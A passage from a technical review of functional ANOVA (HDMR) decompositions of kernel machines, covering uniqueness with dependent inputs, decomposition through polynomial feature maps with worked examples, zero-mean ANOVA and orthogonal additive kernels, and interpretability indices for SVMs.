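For two inputs, the second condition requires only that the largest correlation between a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ be below 1. By a classical result, this maximum is |ρ| for a pair of Gaussian variables. The example therefore has exactly one HDMR for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1.

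The condition is harder to meet with more inputs. Three Gaussian inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.6 violate it, because the part of the matrix for the three single inputs has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such inputs may still have a unique decomposition, though this theorem does not guarantee it. Il Idrissi and colleagues also stress that the decomposition is unique only for a given orthogonality rule. Hierarchical orthogonality comes from choosing, at each order, the space of functions orthogonal to everything below it. Other choices lead to other decompositions.

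Uniqueness fails when two inputs are identical. If x₁ = x₂ in every case, the example function becomes 1 + 2x + x², with f₀ = 2. One valid solution is the limit found above, with f₁ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and the same for f₂. Another is f₁ = 2x₁ + x₁² − 1 and f₂ = 0. In general, one can add any function t(x₁) with mean zero to f₁ and subtract t(x₂) from f₂ without changing the sum in any case that can occur or violating any constraint. One therefore cannot tell from the data which of the two inputs has the effect. The sum f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ is the same in every valid solution, so an analyst can still report a joint effect for the two duplicates. Another option is to drop one of them before decomposing the model.

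For categorical inputs, existence holds more generally than uniqueness. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proves that every function of finitely many categorical inputs has a decomposition satisfying hierarchical orthogonality, however dependent the inputs are. The decomposition is guaranteed to be unique when every combination of categories has positive probability, but real tables rarely meet that requirement. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and a survey of 10,000 people can contain at most 10,000 of them, so many decompositions may fit equally well under the survey's own distribution. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest one, which puts as much as possible into low-order components.

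## Decomposing a kernel machine through its feature map

A kernel machine's prediction is a sum over training points, and every term in that sum involves all the inputs. For many kernels, we can also write the prediction as a weighted sum of fixed functions such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂. Each function is simple enough to split into HDMR components separately, and adding up the weighted components gives the machine's HDMR. Bastian and Rabitz describe this construction for kernels with a finite list of such functions and work it out for polynomial kernels.

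### From training points to features

The fixed functions are the kernel's features, and the list of them is its feature map. Multiplying matching features at two inputs and adding up the products gives the kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σₖ φₖ(x) φₖ(x′)

Substituting this into the machine's formula and collecting the terms that contain the same feature gives

f(x) = Σᵢ ξᵢ K(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x), with wₖ = Σᵢ ξᵢ φₖ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

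The training points now matter only through the feature weights wₖ, one number per feature. The decomposition then takes four steps:

1. Write the kernel as an inner product of features.
2. Compute each feature weight wₖ from the training inputs and their weights ξᵢ.
3. Split each feature into its HDMR components under the chosen input distribution.
4. For every set of variables u, add up the components that belong to u, each multiplied by its feature's weight. If the machine has an added constant, put it into f₀.

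Step 4 works because HDMR is linear, so any weighted sum of components that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. These weighted sums add up to f, so they are the HDMR of f whenever the decomposition is unique.

Step 3 does not use the training outputs. An analyst who retrains the machine on new outputs, with the same kernel and input distribution, can therefore reuse the split features and recompute only the weights.

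### A quadratic kernel by hand

With two inputs, the kernel (x·x′ + 1)² expands to

1 + 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′ + x₁²x₁′² + x₂²x₂′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′

and so has six features: 1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. The factor √2 appears because each feature enters the kernel twice, once for x and once for x′.

Suppose the training data are five points, with output 1 at (0, 0), output 4 at (1, 1), and output 0 at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The kernel machine that fits these outputs exactly gives weight 1 to the first point, 3/8 to the second and −1/8 to each of the other three. At the new input (2, 1), the kernel values are 1, 16, 4, 0 and 4, so the prediction is 1 + 6 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 6.

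To find the weight of the feature √2·x₁x₂, take the product x₁x₂ at the five training points, which is 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying by the training weights and adding gives 3/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/2, so the feature weight is √2/2, or 1/√2. The other weights follow in the same way, and the machine turns out to be

f(x) = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

This is the example function from the previous section. The inputs are again two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ = 1/2. We choose this distribution separately to describe the population of interest, so it need not resemble the five training points. Under this distribution, the features split as follows.

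| Feature | Weight | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √2·x₁ | 1/√2 | 0 | √2·x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| √2·x₂ | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | √2·x₂ | 0 |
| x₁² | 0 | 1 | x₁² − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂² | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₂² − 1 | 0 |
| √2·x₁x₂ | 1/√2 | √2·0.5 | √2·0.4(x₁² − 1) | √2·0.4(x₂² − 1) | √2·(x₁x₂ + 0.3 − 0.4x₁² − 0.4x₂²) |

Multiplying each row by its weight and adding down the columns gives f₀ = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and

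f₁(x₁) = x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1)

which agrees with the direct calculation. The machine gives no weight to the feature x₁², so the curvature in f₁ comes entirely from the last row.

### Splitting the features with a sample of inputs

We can split x₁x₂ with a formula if the inputs are Gaussian. For most real inputs we have only a sample, so we use ordinary regression and regress x₁x₂ on 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₂². The residual is uncorrelated with all five functions and becomes the interaction. The fitted terms in x₁ and x₂, after centring, become the two main effects.

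We can check this against the Gaussian answer. The functions x₁² − 1 and x₂² − 1 each have variance 2, their covariance is 2ρ² = 1/2, and each has covariance 2ρ = 1 with x₁x₂. The linear terms have coefficient zero because they are uncorrelated with x₁x₂ and with both squares. By symmetry the two squares have the same coefficient a, so 2a + a/2 = 1 and a = 0.4. With a sample, we replace these exact moments with averages over the data points. The calculation uses only the inputs, so it can be done with unlabelled data.

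For larger sets of variables, Bastian and Rabitz use the Gram–Schmidt process, which goes through a list of functions in order and subtracts from each one whatever the earlier ones can reproduce. For a given set u, the procedure is:

1. Collect the basis functions of u and of all its subsets, in one block per subset.
2. Order the blocks by the size of the subset, starting with the constant.
3. Run Gram–Schmidt through the whole list.
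4. Keep the last block, which belongs to u itself, and discard the others.

The functions in the last block are uncorrelated with every basis function of every smaller subset, so they satisfy hierarchical orthogonality to the extent that the basis can express it. The analyst repeats this procedure for each set u of interest. On a sample of N cases, each basis function is a column of N values, and a QR decomposition of the matrix these columns form performs the same orthogonalisation as Gram–Schmidt.

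The earlier blocks are unsuitable for the main effects. In the run for x₁ and x₂, Gram–Schmidt processes x₁² before x₂², so it replaces x₂² − 1 with (x₂² − 1) − 0.25(x₁² − 1). This function depends on both variables, so it cannot be part of a main effect of x₂. The coefficients are also misleading, because they depend on the order of the variables. When the process reaches x₁x₂, it subtracts 0.5 times x₁² − 1 and 0.4 times the altered function, which makes the share of x₁ look larger. Reversing the order would make the share of x₂ look larger. The residual is the same in either order, because expanding the altered function gives x₁² − 1 a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, equal to that of x₂² − 1. The main effects should instead use the functions from the separate runs for x₁ and x₂.

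### Solving for the coefficients

After these runs we have one orthogonalised function ψₖ for each original basis function Bₖ. In the example, the Bₖ are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, and the ψₖ, without rescaling, are

1, x₁, x₂, x₁² − 1, x₂² − 1 and x₁x₂ + 0.3 − 0.4x₁² − 0.4x₂²

The remaining task is to rewrite f in terms of the ψₖ. Let cₖ be the coefficient of Bₖ in f, which is the feature weight times the constant in the feature. Let the matrix A hold the coefficients of each ψₖ in one column. The new coefficients ν solve

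A ν = c

and f_u is the sum of νₖψₖ over the functions that belong to u.

Here c = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Only ψ₆ contains x₁x₂, so ν₆ = 1. Since f has no x₁² term, ν₄ − 0.4ν₆ = 0, which gives ν₄ = 0.4, and likewise ν₅ = 0.4. The linear coefficients are ν₂ = ν₃ = 1. Matching the constant terms gives ν₁ − ν₄ − ν₅ + 0.3ν₆ = 1, so ν₁ = 1.5. In general, each ψₖ contains only functions of its own variables and their subsets, so we can order the functions by the size of their variable sets and solve the system from the largest sets down to the constant.

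Read literally, the printed equations of Bastian and Rabitz put the operations in the wrong order. Their first step is to solve A ν = β, where β = (1, √2, √2, 1, 1, √2) contains only the constants of the feature map. This splits the vector of features into one vector for each set of variables. Their second step is to take the inner product of each vector with the machine's feature weights, entry by entry.

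For f = x₁x₂, the only non-zero feature weight is 1/√2, on √2·x₁x₂, so the inner product picks out only the x₁x₂ entry of each vector. In the vector for x₁ that entry is zero, because no orthogonalised function of x₁ alone contains x₁x₂. The equations therefore give f₁ = 0 and f₁₂ = x₁x₂ at every correlation, although the correct main effect at ρ = 1/2 is 0.4(x₁² − 1). The result is worse for f = x₁², which depends only on x₁ but is given an interaction component of about −0.57x₁².

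Multiplying the feature weights into β before solving fixes this. The result is the vector c above, and each ψₖ is then recovered in full when we add up the components. For f = x₁x₂, c has a single 1 in its last entry, the solution has ν₄ = 0.4, and f₁ = 0.4(x₁² − 1).

The appendix to the same paper has an equivalent method that does not have this problem. It puts the values of the orthogonalised functions into the columns of a matrix Φ and the machine's predictions into a vector f, and fits one to the other by least squares:

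(ΦᵀΦ) γ = Φᵀf

The columns for different variable sets may be correlated, so ΦᵀΦ is not diagonal and we have to solve for all the coefficients together. The appendix also lists the basis for Gaussian inputs, but misprints the second function of a standardised input z as z² − √2, which has mean 1 − √2 instead of 0. The correct function is (z² − 1)/√2, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficients printed below the basis fit the correct function, since √2 · 0.4 · (z² − 1)/√2 = 0.4(z² − 1).

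### The 2018 test against an ANOVA kernel

Bastian and Rabitz tested the method on the same type of function, with a constant, two linear terms and a product, using 1,000 points from two Gaussian inputs with correlation 1/2. They fitted one machine with a polynomial kernel and used the sample to decompose it. They fitted a second with an ANOVA kernel, a product of the form (1 + k₁)(1 + k₂) whose main effects and interactions are separate from the start. The single-variable parts of this kernel have mean zero under each input's own distribution, so the kernel doesn't account for the correlation between inputs.

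A plot compares the two estimates of f₁ with the exact HDMR. The estimate from the decomposed polynomial kernel is closer, and the authors attribute the ANOVA kernel machine's error to the missing correlation. This is expected, because an ANOVA kernel leaves all of x₁x₂ in the interaction. With all coefficients equal to 1, the equations as written would give almost a straight line for f₁, so the authors' code presumably used the correct order of operations.

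The test shows that the construction works when the basis is right, but it is weak for practical purposes. It has only two inputs, the polynomial kernel can represent its target exactly, and no error figures or repeated samples are reported.

### When the basis is too small

A machine's own features may be enough to represent f but not to decompose it. For example, the kernel (1 + x₁x₁′)(1 + x₂x₂′) has the features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, so it can represent 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ exactly. But if we use Gram–Schmidt to orthogonalise x₁x₂ against only 1, x₁ and x₂, it subtracts just the mean, leaving x₁x₂ − 1/2.

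This function passes every check the basis allows, because it is uncorrelated with 1, x₁ and x₂. Its correlation with x₁² is nevertheless

2ρ / √(2(1 + ρ²)) = 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63

so a function of x₁ alone can still account for much of it. The resulting main effect is x₁, without the quadratic term, and the interaction has variance 1.25 instead of 0.45. As a share of the variance of f, that is 29 percent instead of 11 percent.

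To fix this, we add x₁² and x₂² to the basis with coefficient zero in c, which leaves the machine unchanged. We can then use these functions to represent the part of x₁x₂ that belongs in the main effects.

How large the basis must be depends on the input distribution. For jointly Gaussian inputs, fixing some of the variables and averaging a polynomial of degree m over the others gives another polynomial of degree at most m. The features of the kernel (x·x′ + 1)^d include every power and product up to total degree d, so they are sufficient for Gaussian inputs. Those of (x·x′)² are not, because they lack the constant and linear terms. For other distributions, even a full polynomial basis can be too small. For example, if the conditional mean of x₂ given x₁ is x₁³, then the conditional mean of x₁x₂ is x₁⁴, which no quadratic basis contains. A simple check is to add single-variable functions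 of higher degree, or splines, and see whether the main effects change.

The sample size also limits how many single-variable basis functions are useful. If there are as many independent ones as data points, a regression on them can reproduce any interaction exactly on the sample, leaving nothing for the interaction term f₁₂.

### Keeping only the low orders

If an analyst wants only components of up to T variables, leaving the others out of the calculation removes unknowns from A ν = c but keeps all the equations. Bastian and Rabitz suggest that this smaller problem has fewer equations than unknowns, and recommend its least-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which a QR decomposition finds efficiently. However, the system has fewer equations than unknowns only if we also delete the equations for the higher-order features, and then we lose the information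 about their weights.

In the example, suppose we delete the equation for x₁x₂ and keep all six unknowns. With the basis functions scaled to variance 1, the least-norm solution gives x₁² − 1 a coefficient of about −0.15 in f₁ instead of the correct 0.4.

Fitting the machine's predictions by least squares on the low-order functions alone is more reasonable, but it generally doesn't give the HDMR components. Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃² from the previous section, with standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂ independent, and x₃ correlated 1/2 with each. Its HDMR has f₃ = x₃² − 1 and no main effects of x₁ or x₂. The best fit with main effects only has (9/7)(x₃² − 1) for x₃, and −(1/14)(x₁² − 1) and −(1/14)(x₂² − 1) for the other two, because the single-variable functions approximate part of the missing interaction. This fit is the right choice for replacing the model with a sum of single-variable functions,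 but the way to get the HDMR components is to solve the full system and drop the higher orders afterwards.

Least-norm solutions are appropriate when the data cannot determine all the coefficients, for example because two basis functions take the same values on the sample. Ferrere and colleagues use one for that purpose in their own least-squares method.

### How the number of features grows

Polynomial kernels are popular partly because training never has to list the features. The decomposition does list them, and so gives up that advantage. The general kernel (γ x·x′ + c)^d has one feature for each product of powers x₁^α₁ ⋯ xₙ^αₙ with total degree at most d, if c and γ are positive. Its constant is the square root of

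d! / (α₀! α₁! ⋯ αₙ!) · c^α₀ · γ^(d − α₀)

where α₀ is the unused part of the degree, d − α₁ − ⋯ − αₙ. For n inputs there are (n + d)!/(n! d!) features:

| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 8 | 45 | 165 | 1,287 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 53,130 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 23,426 | 3,478,761 |

With eight inputs and degree 3, the 165 features consist of one constant, 24 powers of single variables, 84 products of two variables and 56 products of three. No feature of a cubic kernel combines more than three variables, so at most 93 of the 256 possible components are non-zero.

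The orthogonalisation still takes little computation at this size. According to Bastian and Rabitz, the computation needed for each QR decomposition grows in proportion to the number of data points and to the square of the number of basis functions in that run. For a cubic kernel, the largest run covers three variables and has only 20 columns, no matter how many inputs the machine has. With 1,000 data points, all the runs for eight inputs take roughly 50 million arithmetic operations, a trivial amount for a laptop. The final system is the larger burden for machines with many inputs, since A has one row and one column per feature. With 50 inputs and degree 3, A has about 550 million entries, most of them zero.

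Gaussian kernels have infinitely many features and need a different treatment, which the next section gives.

### Choosing the basis first

The alternative is to choose the basis without reference to any kernel. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, take L functions of each input, such as polynomials or splines, and multiply them to get L² products for each pair. To each product they add a correction made of the single-variable functions and a constant:

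φ(x₁, x₂) = φₐ(x₁)φ_b(x₂) + Σ λₖφₖ(x₁) + Σ μₖφₖ(x₂) + C

The correction has 2L + 1 unknowns. We solve for them with 2L + 1 equations, which require φ to have mean zero and to be uncorrelated with each of the 2L single-variable functions. Functions of larger sets of variables are corrected the same way, using the functions of all their subsets. This is the same orthogonalisation as above, but with a small linear system in place of QR. The last step fits the model's outputs by least squares, so the method applies to any model, including one whose formula is unknown.

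Truncation affects this basis differently. With L = 1 and φ₁(x) = x, it reproduces the failure above, because the only function for the pair is x₁x₂ − ρ. With L = 2, it decomposes x₁x₂ correctly but fails on x₁(x₂² − 1), whose average given x₁ is (x₁³ − x₁)/4 at ρ = 1/2, because the basis has no cubic term. The products reach degree 2L while the single-variable functions stop at L, so with correlated Gaussian inputs the highest-degree products always have this problem. A polynomial kernel avoids it by limiting the total degree.

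Chastaing and colleagues prove that the coefficients are unique if the events with zero probability are exactly those that would have zero probability if the inputs were independent. They also prove that the estimated function converges to the true one as the sample grows, but they assume that f can be written exactly in the chosen basis, so the result does not cover truncation error.

The basis is also much larger. Not counting the constant, it has 7,740 coefficients with L = 5, eight inputs and interactions of up to three variables. Even with L = 3 it would have 1,788, compared with 164 for a cubic kernel.

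A related method keeps the basis unchanged and imposes the orthogonality on the coefficients. *Functional data decomposition reveals unexpectedly strong soil moisture-precipitation coupling* (2025) applies it to climate data. Each pair component contains the products of single-variable functions and its own copies of the functions themselves, which act as corrections that cancel its lower-order part. With six inputs, cubic polynomials and two-variable interactions, this takes 243 coefficients. Chastaing and colleagues fix the corrections in advance, which reduces the number to 153. Ferrere and colleagues need no corrections because they divide each product of polynomials by the joint density of its variables, but they have to estimate those densities.

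When there are more coefficients than model evaluations, least squares no longer has a unique solution and the analyst has to select basis functions. Chastaing and colleagues tried two methods: a greedy search that adds and removes functions one at a time, and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. In *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013), Champion, Chastaing and colleagues use one sample to build the basis and a second to fit it by boosting. Each boosting step finds the function that best matches the current residual and adds a fraction of it to the fit.

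Chastaing and colleagues (2013) compared the corrected basis with solving Hooker's constrained least-squares problem directly on ordinary polynomial products. On a standard test function with ten independent inputs, using 1,175 coefficients and 1,500 evaluations, the corrected basis took about 20 seconds and had a mean squared error of 0.0012 per component, compared with 64 seconds and 0.0036 for the constrained method.

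The second test used a cubic polynomial of three Gaussian inputs, two of them with correlation 0.6. The basis had 330 coefficients, but each run had only 300 evaluations. The table gives averages over 50 runs and includes an older method by the same authors that estimates conditional averages repeatedly. The true share of the interaction between the two correlated inputs was 0.0072.

| Method | Non-zero coefficients | Seconds | Mean squared error | Estimated interaction share |
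|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected basis, greedy search | 5.9 | 11.8 | 0.0051 | 0.0041 |
| Corrected basis, lasso | 152.6 | 168.1 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| Constrained least squares | not reported | 30.9 | 0.0079 | 0.0002 |
| Repeated conditional averages | not reported | 30.0 | 0.0065 | −0.0014 |

The greedy search was fastest and matched the lasso's overall error, but it underestimated the small interaction by more than 40 percent. Apart from the constant, the exact decomposition of this polynomial uses only eight of the 330 basis functions. Much of the difficulty therefore came from using polynomials up to degree 10 for a cubic function. A cubic kernel machine with three inputs has 20 features, and 300 evaluations would have been more than enough to determine all their coefficients.

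## Product kernels and kernels built to separate effects

The feature-by-feature method fails for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), which has infinitely many features. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the kernel falls as they move apart. If the inputs are independent, an analyst can do without the features. The squared distance is a sum over the variables, so the kernel is a product of one-variable kernels:

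K(x, x′) = k₁(x₁, x₁′) · k₂(x₂, x₂′) ⋯ k_d(x_d, x_d′), with k_j(x_j, x_j′) = exp(−(x_j − x_j′)²/(2ℓ²))

Any kernel of this form is a product kernel. The polynomial kernel (x·x′ + 1)² is not one, because it does not factor this way.

### Splitting each factor into an average and a rest

For a fixed training input x⁽ⁱ⁾, the factor k_j(x_j, x_j⁽ⁱ⁾) is an ordinary function of x_j. Let m_ij be its average over the distribution of x_j, and let r_ij(x_j) be what remains after subtracting that average. Then

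K(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾) = ∏ⱼ (m_ij + r_ij(x_j))

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^d products, one for each set u of variables. The variables in u contribute their rest and the others contribute their average. Adding up over the training points, with the machine's weights ξᵢ, gives the component

f_u(x_u) = Σᵢ ξᵢ · ∏ r_ij(x_j) · ∏ m_ij

where the first product runs over the variables in u and the second over the variables outside u. These functions add up to f. Each one averages to zero over any of its own variables, because every r_ij does and the inputs are independent. They are therefore the HDMR of the trained machine. Any constant that the machine adds goes into f₀.

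*On ANOVA decompositions of kernels and Gaussian random field paths* (Ginsbourger, Roustant and colleagues, 2014) uses the general version of this step, which splits any function into its average over one variable and a remainder, then repeats the split for every variable. Applying it to both arguments of the kernel gives 4^d terms. For a trained machine, splitting one argument is enough because the training inputs are fixed.

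The formula needs one average for each training point and variable. If x_j is Gaussian with mean μ and variance δ², the average for the Gaussian kernel is

m_ij = ℓ/√(ℓ² + δ²) · exp(−(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ)²/(2(ℓ² + δ²)))

For other distributions, the analyst can average k_j over the observed values of x_j. Evaluating a component then takes about n·d multiplications for n training points, so a five-variable interaction takes no more computation than a main effect.

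### One training point by hand

Suppose a machine has a single training point at (0, 0) with weight 1, and ℓ = 1. Its prediction is a round bump:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2)

Let the inputs be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 3. Each factor then averages 1/√(1 + 3) = 1/2, and the components are

f₀ = 1/4

f₁(x₁) = (exp(−x₁²/2) − 1/2)/2, and the same in x₂ for f₂

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = (exp(−x₁²/2) − 1/2)(exp(−x₂²/2) − 1/2)

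Far from zero the exponentials vanish, which makes the sums easy to check:

| Input | f | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ far from 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| both far from 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Each factor has variance 1/√7 − 1/4, or about 0.128. The main effects therefore have variance 0.032 each, and the interaction has variance 0.016. The total variance is 0.080, which agrees with the direct calculation 1/7 − 1/16. The interaction accounts for 20 percent of the total.

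That share grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the same bump in ten variables, the main effects account for 8 percent of the variance and the pairs for 19 percent, so nearly three quarters lies in components of three or more variables. A longer length scale reduces the share, and with ℓ = 5 the ten main effects account for 97 percent of the variance. A real kernel machine adds many bumps with positive and negative weights, and their high-order parts may cancel, so the analyst has to compute the shares for each machine.

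### What happens when the inputs are dependent

The closed form uses independence twice, to average a product factor by factor and to make the components average to zero. With dependent inputs, the average of f₁₂ given x₁ contains the average of r_i2(x₂) given x₁, which is generally not zero. In the extreme case x₁ = x₂, the bump's interaction is (exp(−x₁²/2) − 1/2)², which is never negative and averages 0.128 rather than zero.

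The components are still the correct HDMR for independent inputs with the same marginal distributions, and an analyst should say so when reporting them. For the actual joint distribution, one option is to fit the corrected basis of Chastaing and colleagues to the machine's predictions.

### Kernels with zero-mean parts

An analyst who has not yet trained a machine can use an ANOVA kernel, the type in the 2018 comparison. Stitson and colleagues named it in the late 1990s, and its general form is

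K(x, x′) = ∏ⱼ (1 + k_j(x_j, x_j′))

Multiplying out the product kernel gives one term for each set of variables, so the prediction splits into one function for each set. With ordinary one-variable kernels, these functions are not the HDMR components, because they need not average to zero, and the function for a pair can still contain main effects.

The remedy in Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2011), *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*, is to change each one-variable kernel first. Let m(x) be the average of k(x, s) over s, and let M be the average of m. The zero-mean kernel is

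k⁰(x, y) = k(x, y) − m(x)m(y)/M

Averaging over x gives m(y) − M·m(y)/M = 0. Subtracting m(y) alone would also give a zero average, but the result would not be symmetric in x and y, as a kernel must be. With k⁰ in place of k in the ANOVA kernel, a trained machine has the components

f_u(x_u) = Σᵢ ξᵢ · ∏ k⁰_j(x_j, x_j⁽ⁱ⁾), with the product over the variables in u

An earlier form of the idea appears in smoothing-spline ANOVA, which Grace Wahba and colleagues applied in 1995 to data on diabetic eye disease. Splines are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and the method fits them while penalising roughness. It builds the main effects and interactions from spaces of splines with mean zero. Durrande and colleagues explain that this construction relies on the particular inner product of a spline space and does not carry over directly to other kernels. Their own construction works for any bounded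 kernel, including the Gaussian.

One test compared zero-mean kernels with the ordinary ANOVA kernel on a standard function of two variables, using 20 observations. With the zero-mean kernels, the average of every component except the constant was below 10⁻¹⁴ in absolute value. With the ordinary ANOVA kernel, the averages were typically between −0.1 and 0.3.

A second test shows the difference between decomposing a machine and decomposing the function it has learned. The true function had five independent inputs, and the researchers fitted machines to 50 designs of 50 points each. The table gives the average share of variance for two one-variable kernels. The Matérn kernel assumes less smoothness than the Gaussian, so it suits this function, which has sharp corners.

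| Component | True share | Matérn | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| x₂ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| x₃ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The Matérn machines recovered the main effects almost perfectly but missed most of the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Their decompositions were exact up to small integration errors, so the interaction was missing because the machines had not learned it from 50 points.

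Durrande and colleagues assume independent inputs throughout. Ginsbourger and colleagues mention a variant by Chastaing and Le Gratiet for sensitivity analysis with dependent ones.

### The orthogonal additive kernel

The ANOVA kernel gives an analyst little control over the orders of interaction, since it includes all of them with fixed relative weights. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, combine the zero-mean kernels with a separate weight for each order, up to an order limit T:

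K(x, x′) = σ₀² + σ₁² e₁ + σ₂² e₂ + … + σ_T² e_T

Here e_q is the sum, over all sets of q variables, of the products of their zero-mean kernels. The kernel built from these sums is called the orthogonal additive kernel. It is used in Gaussian processes, which are kernel machines that also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

Computing e_q term by term soon becomes expensive. With 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and training needs their sum for every pair of training points. A recursion avoids the list. Write z_j for the value of the j-th zero-mean kernel and p_s for the sum of the powers z_j^s over all variables. For pairs,

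e₂ = (p₁² − p₂)/2

because squaring the sum of the z_j produces every square once and every product of two different values twice. In general, starting from e₀ = 1,

e_q = (1/q) · (e_{q−1}p₁ − e_{q−2}p₂ + e_{q−3}p₃ − …), ending with the term in p_q

For example, the values 2, 3 and 4 give p₁ = 9, p₂ = 29 and p₃ = 99. The recursion then gives e₂ = (81 − 29)/2 = 26, which is 6 + 8 + 12, and e₃ = (26·9 − 9·29 + 99)/3 = 24, which is 2·3·4. With 50 inputs and T = 3, the sums need only the first three powers of 50 numbers. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) introduced this way of evaluating all the interactions, but with ordinary one-variable kernels.

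The zero-mean condition changes what such a model learns. Lu and colleagues fitted both versions to noisy values of x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁) sin(5x₂), using nine random starts for each. The ordinary kernels led to three different solutions, and in the one they plot, the interaction included parts of both main effects. The zero-mean kernels led to the same solution every time. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, Duvenaud and colleagues' model had needed an eight-variable interaction. The zero-mean version reached its best accuracy with two main effects and one two-variable interaction, which together explained over 99 percent of the model's variance.

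The model also predicted well on other data. Across 24 regression data sets, its average prediction error was 0.475, compared with 0.478 for a Gaussian process with an unrestricted kernel, 0.455 for gradient boosting and 0.445 for a neural network. Across 29 classification data sets, its average accuracy was 87.2 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for gradient boosting. The boosting and neural network models ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved them.

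The largest test used five million records of particle collisions with eight inputs and T = 2. The model scored 0.865 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and the best neural network in the comparison scored 0.867. Ten components explained 96 percent of the variance of the fitted function.

Lu and colleagues list their implicit assumption that the inputs are independent as a limitation. They transform each continuous input to make it roughly Gaussian, but transforming variables one at a time does not remove dependence between them. When inputs are correlated, the interactions therefore keep parts that belong in the main effects, which is the same error as in the 2018 comparison.

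### Classifiers with orthogonal features

Other researchers keep the separation but return to a finite list of features. *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (Akhalaya, Nestler and Potts, 2024) trains support vector machines directly on products of cosines or wavelets, each containing only a few variables. With ten cosine functions per variable, counting the constant, and at most two variables per product, 20 inputs give 15,571 features instead of 10²⁰. The non-constant cosines average to zero when inputs are spread uniformly over their range. If the inputs are also independent, grouping the features by the variables they contain gives the HDMR.

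The researchers found that penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero, gave better accuracy and clearer interpretations than penalizing their squares.

A classifier learns only from the sign of the underlying function, so its coefficients generally differ from those of that function. For example, x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)³ always have the same sign, so they classify every case identically, but only the second has interaction terms, 3x₁²x₂ and 3x₁x₂². The HDMR of a support vector machine describes its numerical score, and many different scores can give the same classifications.

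A similar effect may appear in experiments with Orthogonal Representation Contribution Analysis (ORCA), a method that Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026) present in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*. ORCA applies to machines with the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∏ⱼ Σₖ pₖ(x_j) pₖ(x_j′), with k from 0 to n

where p₀ is constant and pₖ is a polynomial of degree k. Each feature is a product of one polynomial per variable. ORCA squares the features' coefficients and adds them up by interaction order, by polynomial degree and by variable. Dividing by the total gives shares of the squared norm, which is the quantity that training penalises.

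Soto-Larrosa and colleagues first trained four machines on 1,200 points each, with two inputs and n = 2. A different formula generated the labels in each case:

| Formula behind the labels | Share of single variables | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| linear in x₁ and x₂ | 0.814 | 0.186 |
| quadratic in x₁, linear in x₂ | 0.996 | 0.005 |
| linear terms and a product | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| product only | 0.002 | 0.998 |

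The researchers selected and labelled the test points so that all four machines would have a test accuracy of 90 percent. In the first row, the labels came from a linear formula, yet the interaction share is 19 percent. Most of that share comes from degree-3 terms, like 3x₁²x₂ in the cubic example.

### Kernel norm and variance under the data

ORCA's indices are Sobol indices, but for a particular input distribution rather than that of the data. For Legendre polynomials, this distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. Under it, the polynomials are orthogonal, and all except p₀ have mean zero and variance 1. If the inputs were independent and had this distribution, the terms for each set of variables would form an HDMR component, and their squared coefficients would sum to its variance. This equality is specific to such kernels. The norm of a Gaussian kernel does not equal a variance because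 it also penalises rapid variation.

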